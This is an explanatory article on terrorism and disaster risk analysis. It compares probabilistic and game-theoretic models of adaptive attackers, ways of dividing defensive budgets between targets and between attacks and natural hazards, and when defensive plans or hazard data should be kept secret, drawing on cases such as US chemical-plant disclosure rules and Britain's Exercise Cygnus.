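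| Defence | No useful research (0, 1) | Research on B (0.4, 0.6) | Research on both (0.3, 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard only A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Guard only B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding only B could lead to up to 342,000 expected deaths, compared with at most 144,000 for splitting, so splitting is the robust choice. But if the attacker can't do any useful research, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than guarding B, as the first column shows.

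What a defender gives up by planning for the worst case also depends on how many possibilities she lists. A short list may omit what the attacker really knows, while a very long one will include attackers with implausibly extensive knowledge, and she will spend her budget defending against them. Robust optimisation removes the need to choose one set of probabilities, but deciding which sets to take seriously still requires a judgement about the attacker.

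### Putting the attacker's decision into the analysis

Analysts had a way to calculate the attacker's choice well before this dispute. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, keep the structure of a PRA but derive the attack probabilities from the terrorists' point of view. American experts estimate how likely a group thinks each attack is to succeed, and how much the group would value the success. Multiplying the two gives the attack's expected utility to the group. The model then makes the probability of each attack, once a group has decided to attack, proportional to that utility:

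P(attack i) = utility of attack i ÷ sum of the utilities of all the attacks

In the two-plan example, an attacker who values both successes equally would choose A with probability 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third, and B with probability two thirds. With these probabilities and the original vulnerabilities, guarding only B saves 360,000 lives and splitting the defence saves 400,000. The analyst would therefore split the defence, as Brown and Cox advise, but partly by luck, because proportional probabilities allow for her uncertainty about what the group wants, whereas the attacker in the example switches to A because of something he has learned.

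In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee preferred to assume that the attacker makes the most damaging choice available. In one of the report's models, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage using what she has bought. DHS called this worst-case planning. It argued that it was unrealistic to expect terrorists to know what a biological attack would do, since even the American government, with years of work on computer models, could not always predict this.

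The committee admitted that the model was very conservative but considered that good management. It added that if terrorists want something other than deaths, the defender will do better than the model predicts. That is true of the number of deaths, but the defender may still have stocked a vaccine against a disease that no terrorist could have spread and lacked one that she needed.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) proposes combining statistical risk analysis with game theory. Standard game theory often assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and options, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) calls this assumption unrealistic. It also points out that a game may have several equilibria, which leaves the defender unsure which one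 to plan for.

Analysts use adversarial risk analysis to advise only one side. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2022) describes how the analyst writes down her beliefs about the opponent's aims, capabilities, probabilities and type of strategic reasoning. She then solves his decision problem as he would. Because she is unsure about the inputs, she gets a probability for each action he might take, which she can use to choose her own best response.

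If she thinks it equally likely that the attacker can research B and that he can do no useful research, the attack probabilities are equally likely to be (0.4, 0.6) or (0, 1), which average to (0.2, 0.8). Guarding only B leads to 120,000 expected deaths, the average of 60,000 and 180,000, while splitting leads to 132,000. She should therefore guard B. Robust optimisation over the same two possibilities would have her split, because the worst case is then 144,000 deaths instead of 180,000. Both methods account for the attacker's research, but only adversarial risk analysis requires her to estimate how likely it is.

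### What remains in dispute

The two sides were closer in principle than the tone of their exchange suggests, since neither defends a threat figure that stays the same whatever the defender does. Ezell and his colleagues would revise the probabilities whenever the defences change, and they call for using several kinds of model side by side. Brown and Cox agree that an analyst can model what the attacker might learn, for example with a decision tree, and their own example is entirely a probability calculation.

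Brown and Cox disagree with Ezell about how much experts can know. In a letter to the journal, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. They are right about the particular fact that the attacker discovers, such as whether plan B will work. But the analyst in the two-plan example only needs to realise that the attacker could discover it, and a good intelligence service may well know what a group is able to rehearse.

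Ezell also objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The examples do refute the claim that terrorists and natural hazards call for the same kind of conditioning, but they are not evidence that robust optimisation would have served DHS better.

Brown and Cox also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research, they say, found expert forecasts of political and military events slightly less useful than random guesses. If experts forecast that poorly, it is a problem for both the formula and adversarial risk analysis, which also needs their opinions on the attacker's aims and reasoning. Later reviews have not settled the matter. The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) describes the 2008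 review as somewhat more optimistic than one from 2011, which concluded that nobody had established a basis for assigning probabilities to attacks by adaptive adversaries. Bioterrorist attacks are too rare for anyone to check the competing methods against a record of results.

However, a planner often doesn't need an exact figure. Suppose the attacker in the two-plan example can research either B or nothing. Guarding only B is better if the chance that he can research nothing is above 37.5 per cent, and below that it is better to split the defence. Experts whose estimates of that chance range from 5 to 30 per cent disagree widely, but they should all split the defence. If their estimates range from 20 to 60 per cent, the choice of method will decide where the money goes.

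## How should protection be divided among targets, and between attacks and disasters?

A planner facing a chance threat does best to spend money where each unit reduces expected damage most. If an attacker will see the defences before choosing a target, she does best to spread the money to minimise the damage from the worst attack he could still make. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) derives both rules from a model in which every unit spent at a site reduces the damage there by the same amount.

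### Focusing and spreading

The two rules can divide the same budget very differently, as an invented example shows. A planner has 10 units to spend on two sites. Damage at site 1 would be 100, and each unit spent there reduces it by 3. Damage at site 2 would be 90, and each unit spent there reduces it by 5.

If a storm is equally likely to hit either site, a unit spent at site 1 saves 1.5 on average and a unit spent at site 2 saves 2.5. The planner should therefore spend everything on site 2, which cuts the damage there to 40 and the expected loss to (100 + 40) ÷ 2 = 70. She should switch to site 1 only if the storm has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of striking there.

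A strategist who saw this plan would attack site 1 and do 100 of damage. To limit him, the planner has to lower the damage at site 1 until it is no more attractive than site 2. Spending 7.5 units on site 1 and 2.5 on site 2 leaves 77.5 at each:

Site 1: 100 − (3 × 7.5) = 77.5

Site 2: 90 − (5 × 2.5) = 77.5

If the defender moved any money from one site to the other, the attacker would attack the site that lost it. Three quarters of the defender's budget now goes to the site where each unit of money does less good.

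Golany and colleagues note that neither rule matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally. The table also includes a plan that divides the budget in proportion to the potential damage.

| Plan | Spent on site 1 | Spent on site 2 | Expected loss to a storm | Loss to a strategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 0 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Proportional | 5.3 | 4.7 | 75.3 | 84.2 |
| Spread | 7.5 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

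The proportional plan is a compromise between focusing and spreading, and in this example it never does better than both, whatever the probability that the threat is a strategic attacker rather than a storm.

Spreading the budget can still leave some sites unprotected. A third site with 70 of damage at stake would get no money, because the strategist can already do 77.5 of damage elsewhere. But a third site where the damage starts at 95 and falls by only 1 per unit would take about 6 of the 10 units, and the strategist could then do about 89 of damage wherever he struck. One valuable site that is hard to protect can therefore use up most of a budget.

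The contrast between the rules is sharpest when each unit of protection does as much good as the one before. In practice the first lock on a door probably helps more than the tenth, so a planner who faces only storms may also have reason to divide her money, though she would divide it differently from one who faces an attacker. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems* (2025), which uses data on school shootings, examines defences arranged in layers, one inside another. A defender facing a random threat invests more in the outer layers, while one facing a strategic attacker splits the money so that the attacker has no reason to prefer any one layer.

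### When the attacker chooses how hard to try

The strategist in the two-site example chooses only where to strike. In the model that Zhuang and Bier built, he also chooses how much effort to put in. They illustrate it with a single target whose probability of damage is:

P = a ÷ (10(a + d + c))

Here a is the attacker's effort, d is what the defender spends on protection, and c is the target's inherent security, such as thick walls that were there already. Extra effort always helps the attacker, but by less and less, and P never reaches one in ten. If he values the damage at u, measured in the same units as his effort, he gains u × P − a on average. He should add effort until one more unit would cost as much as it gains him. That gives:

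a = √(u(d + c)/10) − d − c, or zero if this is negative

The next table gives the results for u = 500 and c = 1. The last column shows what a planner would expect if she assumed the attacker's effort would stay where it was before she spent anything.

| Defence (d) | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Probability if effort stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
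| 24 | 10.4 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 35.9 | 6.1 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 49 | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |

With no defence, the attacker's chances are already close to the one-in-ten ceiling, so extra effort would gain him little. Moderate protection lowers his chances and gives him a reason to try harder. At d = 11.5 he has doubled his effort, and the planner gets only about two thirds of the reduction she expected. Beyond that point, extra protection makes him cut back. His effort returns to its original level at d = 35.9, and above that level his response makes the defence work better than she expected.

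At d = 49 the attacker gives up. His first unit of effort would raise his chance of success by 1 in 500, which is just enough to offset the effort, and later units would be worth less. In general, the deterrence threshold, the level of defence at which an attack stops being worthwhile, is u/10 − c. A planner who ignored how the attacker responds to defence would still expect a 1.1 per cent chance of damage at d = 49, and might conclude that she needed to spend more.

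An attacker's effort rises with defence only until d reaches u/40 − c, so an attacker whose u is below 40c cuts back as soon as the defender spends anything. If u is below 10c, he never attacks. With c = 1, an attacker who values the damage at 25 (u = 25) puts about 0.6 units of effort into attacking an undefended target and gives up once the defence reaches 1.5.

Deterring an attacker completely can also cost too much. If the defender values the damage at 500 too, she loses about 43 on average by leaving the target undefended. Her best choice is to spend 11.5, which brings her spending and average loss down to a total of 36.5. Spending 49 would remove the risk, but that is more than she would lose by doing nothing. Against the attacker who values the damage at only 25, full deterrence costs 1.5 and is clearly worth it.

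Zhuang and Bier offer the model for qualitative insight, not for setting budgets. Its parameters are hard to estimate, and it requires each side to know the other's aims and options. *A review of attacker-defender games* (2024) reports that most articles in the field derive closed-form solutions, which are exact formulas for the best choices. These formulas make the reasoning easy to check but usually depend on simple assumptions. For example, the doubling of effort in the table follows from one convenient formula for P, and nobody has measured it in a real group. The more general conclusion, that protection can make an attacker try harder or give up, depends less on the exact formula.

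### Dividing money between attacks and disasters

If a planner spends money on protection against both attacks and natural disasters, the last unit spent on each should reduce her expected loss by the same amount. Otherwise she could reduce the loss further by moving money from one to the other. Zhuang and Bier derive this condition for a sequential game and say it resembles a result by Powell (2007). To their knowledge, his exploratory analysis was the only earlier rigorous model that divided money between terrorism and natural disasters while letting the attacker choose how much effort to make.

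The attacker's response changes how much a unit of protection reduces risk. In the example with u = 500, the first unit spent on guards would cut the probability of damage by 0.011 if the attacker's effort stayed the same, but cuts it by only 0.006 after he responds. Suppose a unit spent on a flood wall would cut the probability of equally costly damage by 0.008. A planner who ignores the attacker's response would spend her first unit on guards, even though the flood wall would reduce risk more. At higher levels of defence, each extra unit also discourages the attacker's effort, so she would underestimate the benefit of more guards.

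Adding targets can also shift the defender's spending towards protection from disasters. Zhuang and Bier give an example with two targets, in which each extra unit of effort or spending is a greater burden than the last. The attacker values damage to target 1 at 100 and damage to target 2 at 3,000, while the defender would lose 200 at target 1 and 150 at target 2. With only target 1, she would spend 1 unit protecting it from attack and nothing on natural disasters. When target 2 is added, the attacker turns all his effort to it. The defender then spends 0.5 on protecting target 2 from attack and 0.4 on protecting target 1 from natural disaster. She no longer protects target 1 from attack, although she would lose more there than at target 2.

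An attacker may also find several targets worth attacking together when none is worth attacking alone. Zhuang and Bier show that this can happen if he is risk-seeking, meaning here that he values two successes at more than twice the value of one. They suggest this may help explain why the September 11 hijackers chose four targets and why the bombers in Madrid and London struck several trains or buses on the same day. A defender who especially fears very large losses may likewise protect a group of targets when none would justify the cost alone.

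Because attackers can switch to less defended targets, Zhuang and Bier expect protection against terrorism to become less cost-effective as the number of targets grows. They concluded in 2007 that the Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to emphasize terrorism so much more than natural disasters. But their argument applies only to hardening, which means protecting individual sites with things like barriers and guards. Intelligence and border security can stop attackers whichever site they have chosen, or before they have chosen one.

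*Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) modelled the choice between hardening individual targets and funding overarching protections, which included public health and emergency response as well as intelligence and border security. Officials can compare two buildings fairly easily, but it is much harder to compare strengthening a building with reducing the chance that someone smuggles a weapon across the border. In a case study of important sites in Wisconsin, the model's division of money was in some cases substantially better than the officials' division. However, "better" was defined by the model itself, so the comparison doesn't show that the model's budget would have prevented more harm.

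### Attackers who are only partly strategic

A planner often doesn't know whether an attacker will study the defences. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, therefore gave their attacker some probability of being strategic. A strategic attacker sees how the government has divided its money and strikes where the expected loss is greatest, while a non-strategic one chooses among cities with fixed probabilities that don't depend on that division.

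The model covered 47 American urban areas and used estimates of expected property losses from terrorism, which ranged from $413 million in New York to $0.2 million in Fresno, California. Its budget was the $675 million these areas received in federal urban security grants in 2004. New York received $47 million, or 7 per cent of the money, although it accounted for just over half of the expected losses. Fresno received about $7 million, some 35 times its expected loss. The grants protect more than property, but it is hard to see how any plausible measure of loss would justify those shares.

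In one illustration, the attacker is strategic with a probability of 80 per cent, and each $1 million of protection cuts his chance of success by about 1 per cent. The best plan gives New York about $298 million, Chicago $171 million and San Francisco $100 million. Almost all the rest goes to Washington and Los Angeles, with about half a million dollars for Philadelphia. This reduces the expected loss from an attack on any of these six cities to about $21 million. Boston, with $18 million at stake, gets nothing, because a strategic attacker would do more damage in any of the six. When protection is a hundred times as effective and the attacker is fully strategic, the best plan spreads the money over all 47 areas.

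Shan and Zhuang compared two governments with mistaken beliefs, one certain that the attacker is strategic and the other certain that he isn't. In their main cases, the government that assumed a strategic attacker lost no more than the other unless the probability of a non-strategic attacker exceeded a threshold that was always at least 0.73. The threshold stayed above 0.58 when they varied the budget, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 0.5 in extreme cases.

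The two-site example gives a similar result. If p is the probability that the threat is a strategist, the average loss is 70 + 30p when all protection goes to site 2 and 77.5 when it is spread. Spreading is better once p exceeds 0.25, so a planner should focus on site 2 only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that nobody will adapt to her plan. Mistaking a strategist for chance adds 22.5 to her average loss, whereas the opposite mistake adds 7.5.

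However, the threshold depends on how the non-strategic attacker chooses targets. In the main cases, he either attacks the most valuable city or picks with equal probability among the top two, the top five or all 47. A government that prepares for a strategic attacker will usually have protected the most valuable cities anyway, while one that expects attacks only on the top two leaves San Francisco unprotected. Preparing for a strategic attacker would work less well against a man who attacks a shopping centre because he lives beside it. Shan and Zhuang also assume that the government knows the non-strategic attacker's probabilities and agrees with the strategic attacker about what each city is worth.

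These results are a fairly good reason to prepare for adaptation when a planner is unsure about a human opponent.

### What all-hazards planning can cover

A planner can avoid part of the choice between attacks and disasters by buying protection that works against both. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) find that if this all-hazards protection is cheap enough, the defender needs nothing else. As its price rises, she adds protection against either attacks or disasters, whichever is more cost-effective. She stops buying all-hazards protection once it costs more than the two separate protections combined. For example, if a unit of storm protection costs 3 and a unit of attack protection costs 4, a measure that provides both may be worth buying at 5 but not at 8.

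Shatterproof glass protects people from flying fragments in both storms and bombings. GAO used this example in 2005 to show that protecting critical infrastructure, which the Department of Homeland Security had listed as a terrorism capability, also involved a good deal of preparing for ordinary disasters. Safer rail cars would reduce deaths in both bombings and accidental collisions.

Preparations for attacks and disasters overlap most in response and recovery. All 21 of the department's response capabilities and all three of its recovery capabilities applied to every kind of emergency. They included emergency medical care, shelter, the distribution of medical supplies, damage inspections and the restoration of power and transport. A chemical attack calls for much the same work as a spill from a tanker. After the World Trade Center attack, about 15 uninjured or "worried well" people sought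 treatment for every person who did so for smoke inhalation. One public health official expected doctors to see something similar in an outbreak of disease.

GAO's figure of 30 shared capabilities out of 36 probably overstates how much attacks have in common with natural hazards. GAO counted bomb disposal as shared because police bomb squads had existed long before 2001 and did not deal only with terrorists, but bomb disposal is no use in an earthquake. The count also gives each capability equal weight, so it can't show how much money or effort the shared ones deserve.

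First responders saw a similar pattern. Of the 54 departments that answered GAO's question about response, 37 said responding to terrorism was similar to responding to other disasters. On prevention, 29 of 52 said the work was different. The sample was not representative, but FEMA makes the same distinction. It now groups 32 core capabilities into five areas and defines one of them, prevention, entirely in terms of stopping terrorism.

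Zhuang and Bier object that all-hazards planning tends to favour emergency response over prevention. An official who ranks capabilities by how many kinds of emergency they serve will put shelters near the top and intelligence near the bottom, even if intelligence would save more lives. They also object that the approach ignores how attackers respond, which matters most for measures an attacker can avoid. Strengthening one bridge against earthquakes and bombs may lead an attacker to target another bridge, but it does not change the other bridge's earthquake risk. The planner should therefore count the full benefit against earthquakes but only part of the benefit against bombs.

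Emergency response is harder for an attacker to avoid, since an ambulance service can treat casualties wherever he strikes. It may also help prevent attacks. If better medical care reduces the value that an attacker who wants deaths places on an attack from 500 to 300, the deterrence threshold in Zhuang and Bier's formula falls from 49 to 29. At a defence of 11.5, his effort drops from 12.5 to 6.9 and the probability of damage from 0.050 to 0.035. Zhuang and Bier do not include emergency response in their analysis, so this is only an extension of their formula, and it would not apply to an attacker who mainly wanted publicity. But it fits their view that all-hazards approaches become relatively more attractive than hardening when there are many possible targets.

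The White House's March 2025 executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, called for American critical infrastructure policy to move from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one. That could correct the bias against prevention if officials work out how attackers would respond to each measure. If they assume the probability of each threat is fixed, they will overvalue protection that attackers can easily avoid.

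Shared capabilities also need enough capacity for an attack designed to overload them. GAO noted that terrorism could require more capabilities at once, or more people and equipment for each. A city that plans its ambulances and hospital beds around past storms may have the right equipment for a bombing but too little of it for four on the same morning.

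## When should a defensive plan be kept secret?

Zhuang and Bier conclude that a defender should usually advertise what she spends on protection, even if she expects attackers to study her defences. They prove that a defender who moves first and lets the attacker see her choice does at least as well as one who keeps it secret, so long as the attacker has a single best response to that choice.

### Why it can help to be seen

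In this model, letting the attacker see the defender's spending can't make her worse off. Suppose that when both sides choose simultaneously, there is an equilibrium in which the defender spends d, the attacker puts in effort a, and each choice is a best response to the other. Now suppose the attacker sees her spending before he chooses. If she still spends d, he will still choose a, because it is his only best response, and her loss is the same as under secrecy. If another amount would serve her better once he has reacted to it, she can spend that instead.

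The single-target formula shows that publicity can help the defender, depending on how much the attacker values the damage. Suppose he values it at 25 and she would lose 500. If he can see the defence, she spends 1.5 units, he gives up, and she has no other cost. If he can't see it, this outcome is unstable, because she would spend nothing if she were sure he would stay away, and he would then attack. In equilibrium she spends about 1.3 units, he spends about 0.1, and the target has a 0.5 per cent chance of damage. Her spending and average loss total about 3.6, more than double the cost of deterring him openly. But if he also values the damage at 500, she spends 11.5 in either case and gains nothing from publicity.

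A defender can benefit from a gap that the attacker can see. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. She sometimes leaves a location undefended, and sometimes prefers to keep one vulnerable even when she could make it safer at no cost. Presumably a poorly guarded warehouse can draw an attacker away from a hospital, but only if he knows that the warehouse is poorly guarded.

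The condition that the attacker has a single best response matters because secrecy can help when it isn't met. Suppose a defender has one guard for two gates, and the attacker gets in only if he picks the unguarded gate. If she places the guard by a secret coin toss, he has an even chance at either gate, so he has two best responses and the theorem doesn't apply. If she posts the guard where he can see, he gets in every time. Zhuang and Bier's games often avoid this problem because their defender chooses an amount of money, which she can vary smoothly, whereas one guard can't be split between two gates. The defender with one guard could, however, publish the odds of the coin toss and hide only the result.

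The theorem also covers only how much the defender spends on each target, and a full plan contains much more than that. An attacker who knows that a plant has spent $2 million on its fence still doesn't know which stretch has no camera. In the model, both sides also know how well the money works, though Zhuang and Bier doubt that relaxing this assumption within reason would change their results much. They cite the work with Oliveros and Samuelson, but there the defender lacks information, and the case for secrecy is stronger when the attacker does.

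### When protection points to the weak spot

Managers usually know more than outsiders about where their sites are weak. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, describes the dilemma this creates. Adding protection to a weak site reduces the expected loss from an attack there, but an attacker who sees the added protection may infer that the site is weak and choose to attack it.

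Suppose one of two pumping stations has a hidden flaw. The manager knows which one, but the attacker thinks either is equally likely. An attack would succeed 90 per cent of the time at the flawed station and 50 per cent at the sound one. A team of guards lowers the chance of success by 20 points at one station, or by 10 points at each if she splits the team. If she always guards the flawed station, an attacker who sees the guards and understands her reasoning will attack there and succeed 70 per cent of the time. If she splits the team, he has to guess which station is flawed, and his chance of success is 80 per cent if he guesses right and 40 per cent if he guesses wrong, an average of 60. She therefore does better to split the team, as if she didn't know which station had the flaw.

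The answer changes if guards are especially effective against the flaw. Suppose the full team would cut the attacker's chance of success at the flawed station from 90 per cent to 45, and half the team would cut it to 67.5. Openly guarding the flawed station sends the attacker to the sound one, where he succeeds half the time. Splitting the team gives him an average chance of about 54 per cent. Powell's general result is similar: a defender should hide what she knows when weak sites are no easier to protect than strong ones, but may do better to act on it openly when they are easier. In this example, she would do better still if she could hide the guards and put them all at the flawed station. The attacker would then have to guess where to strike, and would succeed 47.5 per cent of the time.

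A defender can also reveal only part of what she has done. *Secrecy in Defensive Allocations as a Strategy for Achieving More Cost-Effective Attacker Deterrence* (Dighe, Zhuang and Bier, 2009) examines a defender who discloses her total protection but not which targets have it. Suppose an attack costs 6, success is worth 10, and the defender can make one of two sites impregnable. If the attacker sees which one, he attacks the other and gains 4. If he knows only that one of them is impregnable, an attack brings in 5 on average and costs 6, so he does not attack. If she had hidden everything, he might have attacked, thinking both sites were open.

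Deception goes further than secrecy. A shop might, for example, put up an empty camera housing. Zhuang and Bier collected the arguments for secrecy and deception in *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland-Security Resource Allocation* (2010). Attackers who learn how cheap empty housings are will take less notice of real cameras, but a signal does not have to be fully reliable to be worth sending. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) modelled cyberattacks and found equilibria in which the defender gains by sending noisy signals, which give the attacker some information but may mislead him. In some of these equilibria the signals deter the attacker, while in another, which they call somewhat counter-intuitive, the defender gains by getting him to attack more. Computer security teams do something comparable with honeypots, decoy machines that waste an intruder's time and record his methods.

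All these models depend on the attacker considering why the defender made her choices. An attacker who simply avoids guards will not take them as a sign of weakness, so the guarded station in Powell's dilemma is the safer one against him. The case for hiding protection is therefore strongest against capable groups.

### Secrets that can be replaced

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, so the enemy will probably learn the design eventually. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it was relying on a secret design, it has to replace the whole system once the design leaks.

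Computer scientists have a slogan for this principle, "no security through obscurity", which seems to conflict with the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to establish when each is right. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, for instance by showing them how to fix a flaw. The two answers give four categories, shown here with examples from a water company.

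| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: the encryption method that protects its messages | Information sharing: a flaw in a pump controller that many companies use |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: the street map around the plant | Military: where the guards are tonight |

Hidden defences work best against a first attack, before the attacker has had a chance to practise. A raiding party that walks into a concealed trap may not get another try, whereas a hacker can test a firewall repeatedly and learn from each failure. Mass-market software and encryption can also be attacked easily and repeatedly, so their secrets don't last. CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, summarises Swire's argument that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive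 or pointless.

Swire thinks the choice also depends on how the defenders are organised. An army can check who its own people are, tell only them about a weakness and order them to fix it. A software company can't reach its customers privately or command them, so it may have to tell everyone. Even so, he thinks open-source advocates underestimate how often secrecy helps. Nobody should publish a password or the combination to a safe, and surveillance may work better if its targets don't know about it.

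A water plant falls somewhere between the military base and the firewall. A saboteur can walk along the fence every week, but he may get only one chance to see how the control room responds to a false alarm. The plant's managers can therefore reasonably hope to keep that response secret, but they can't expect to hide the fence.

The layout of the buildings is a harder case, because the managers can't change it after a leak the way they can change a key. That is a reason to protect the drawings carefully, but also not to depend on their secrecy, since builders, former staff and visitors all know part of the layout, and one leak would expose it for decades. Kerckhoffs would advise the managers to assume that the saboteur has the drawings, and to keep secret the things that are easy to change, such as access codes and the guards' rota.

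The security writer Bruce Schneier is more suspicious of official secrecy. In *Locks and Full Disclosure*, he observes that attackers don't keep secrecy agreements, and that software flaws are often common knowledge among hackers by the time the press reports them. He criticised the American attorney general, John Ashcroft, for trying to hide the details of counterterrorism measures, arguing that terrorists might still learn about them from one another, while the public could not judge whether they worked. This objection is stronger for measures that attackers meet repeatedly, such as airport searches, than for those they might meet only once.

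### The chemical plants' worst cases

American plants that held more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals had to submit a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by 21 June 1999. According to the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, the programme behind each plan had to include a five-year accident history, measures to prevent accidents, an emergency response programme and an "offsite consequence analysis". This analysis estimates how a release, including the worst case, would affect the area outside the plant. The prospect of these analyses appearing on the internet started a dispute about who should be able to read them.

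Residents could use an analysis to find out whether a toxic cloud might reach their homes or their children's school. They could then ask the owner to store less of the chemical or switch to a safer one, and an owner who knew the neighbours would read the analysis had a reason to make the change before they asked. Fire crews could work out how far to evacuate and what equipment to bring. But an attacker with the whole national database could sort it by the number of people in danger. That would give him the list of most damaging targets that a strategic attacker needs and would otherwise have to compile himself.

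The U.S. Congress settled on a compromise, the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which President Clinton signed on 5 August 1999. It kept the analyses from general release for up to a year. In that time the president had to assess how much posting them on the internet would increase the risk of terrorism and how far disclosure encouraged companies to prevent accidents, then write rules that took account of both. Congress therefore restricted the data before it had measured either effect.

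The rules would let any member of the public see paper copies of the analyses for a limited number of plants, anywhere in the country. The EPA also had to set up a database that people could read but not copy. State and local officials and emergency responders could use the analyses for plants in their own state, share them with their counterparts in neighbouring states, and request others. Qualified researchers could get the data, including the plants' names, but could not pass it on. Officials who wilfully released restricted analyses, or a state or national ranking based on them, faced fines of up to $1 million a year but not prison. Most plants had to hold a public meeting within six months to explain what their plan meant for the area, and certify to the FBI that they had done so. Small businesses could post a summary instead.

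The compromise relied on neighbours and strategic attackers needing different information. A family needs to know about one or two plants and can read about them in an afternoon, while a group looking for the worst possible target has to compare thousands, which is slow with paper copies. Residents therefore lost little when the ranking was restricted. Anyone who wanted to show the public which companies ran the greatest risks lost more, since researchers could study the data but not publish it.

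The restrictions had gaps. An attacker who had already chosen a plant needed only one file. A group with enough patience could collect paper copies and build its own ranking of plants, because the penalties applied only to officials, responders and approved researchers. Owners could publish their own analyses. The law covered only the plans themselves and databases made from them, so a fire chief could apparently still describe the danger in his own words.

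Publicising a danger can also lead someone to remove it. If neighbours' complaints persuade a plant to replace its chlorine with something harmless, the old analysis is useless to an attacker. But if the plant can't or won't change, the danger remains and more people know about it. Disclosure is therefore easier to defend for hazards that the owner can reduce quickly.

### A plan the threat could not read

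When a plan is kept secret, fewer people can find its flaws or prepare to carry it out. A hospital can't rehearse its part in a plan it hasn't seen, and two towns may both be counting on the same ambulances. Secrecy might be worth these drawbacks if it keeps something useful from an attacker. British preparations for a pandemic show what can happen when plans are kept secret even though there is no attacker to hide them from.

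Exercise Cygnus took place over three days in October 2016. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), more than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together a region's emergency and public services. They rehearsed the seventh week of a flu pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that the country's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

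*What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (Pegg, 2020) recounts that the organisers wrote their report the following year and gave it to the participants. The public did not see it until the *Guardian* published a leaked copy in May 2020, when Covid-19 had already killed tens of thousands of people in Britain. Moosa Qureshi, a doctor, had requested the findings in April. *Information Commissioner intervenes in doctor's fight for publication of Cygnus Report* (Leigh Day, 2020), a notice from his lawyers, reports that six months later the information regulator had to order the health department to answer him. The department published the report that October, and Qureshi pointed out in *Response to announcement of publication of Cygnus Report* (Leigh Day, 2020) that the same text had already leaked. In June 2021 the regulator ordered the department to release two more documents.

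Publishing the fact that hospitals are short of beds does not help a flu virus, but many of the people who could have used the findings of a flu exercise did not have them. One finding was that if hospitals moved patients out to free up beds, social care services would have to take them in. Councils arrange much of that care, yet Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports the Covid-19 Inquiry heard that Whitehall had kept the lessons of the exercise secret from local government. Only a few local forums had taken part and could have learned something from being there.

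Publication might not have fixed the problems. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that nobody mentioned the exercise's main conclusion when ministers met to discuss pandemic flu in February 2017. Exercise Alice, an earlier rehearsal for an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS, had produced 12 actions, including a paper on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and neither the paper nor the comparison was finished before Covid-19 arrived. The Inquiry criticised officials for failing to share and debate the lessons, but also for treating the reports as an end in themselves. Wider publication would at least have let outsiders ask why the government had not acted on the lessons.

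The government kept the details of Exercise Alice secret until October 2021 on grounds of national security. This had some justification, because someone planning to release a virus might have learned from the report that the country had no way to test people on a large scale. But the same weakness left the country exposed to any dangerous virus, including the natural ones that were much more likely to arrive. Fixing it required money and political attention, which are hard to get for a problem that is kept secret.

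Some documents about natural threats contain other information worth protecting. In June 2026 an MP complained in Parliament that the government had released an intelligence assessment of ecosystem collapse only after a freedom of information request, and only in redacted form (Hansard, 2026). A foreign government mentioned in the assessment might read it, even though the natural threat itself can't.

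The rules have since moved towards openness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends in *About this module* that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. Ministers announced the three main dates of the next big pandemic rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, before it began in September 2025, and promised to publish the lessons (Hansard, 2025). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* schedules the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the last of those dates, though a fourth phase of the exercise was due to follow in 2026.

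### What to publish and what to protect

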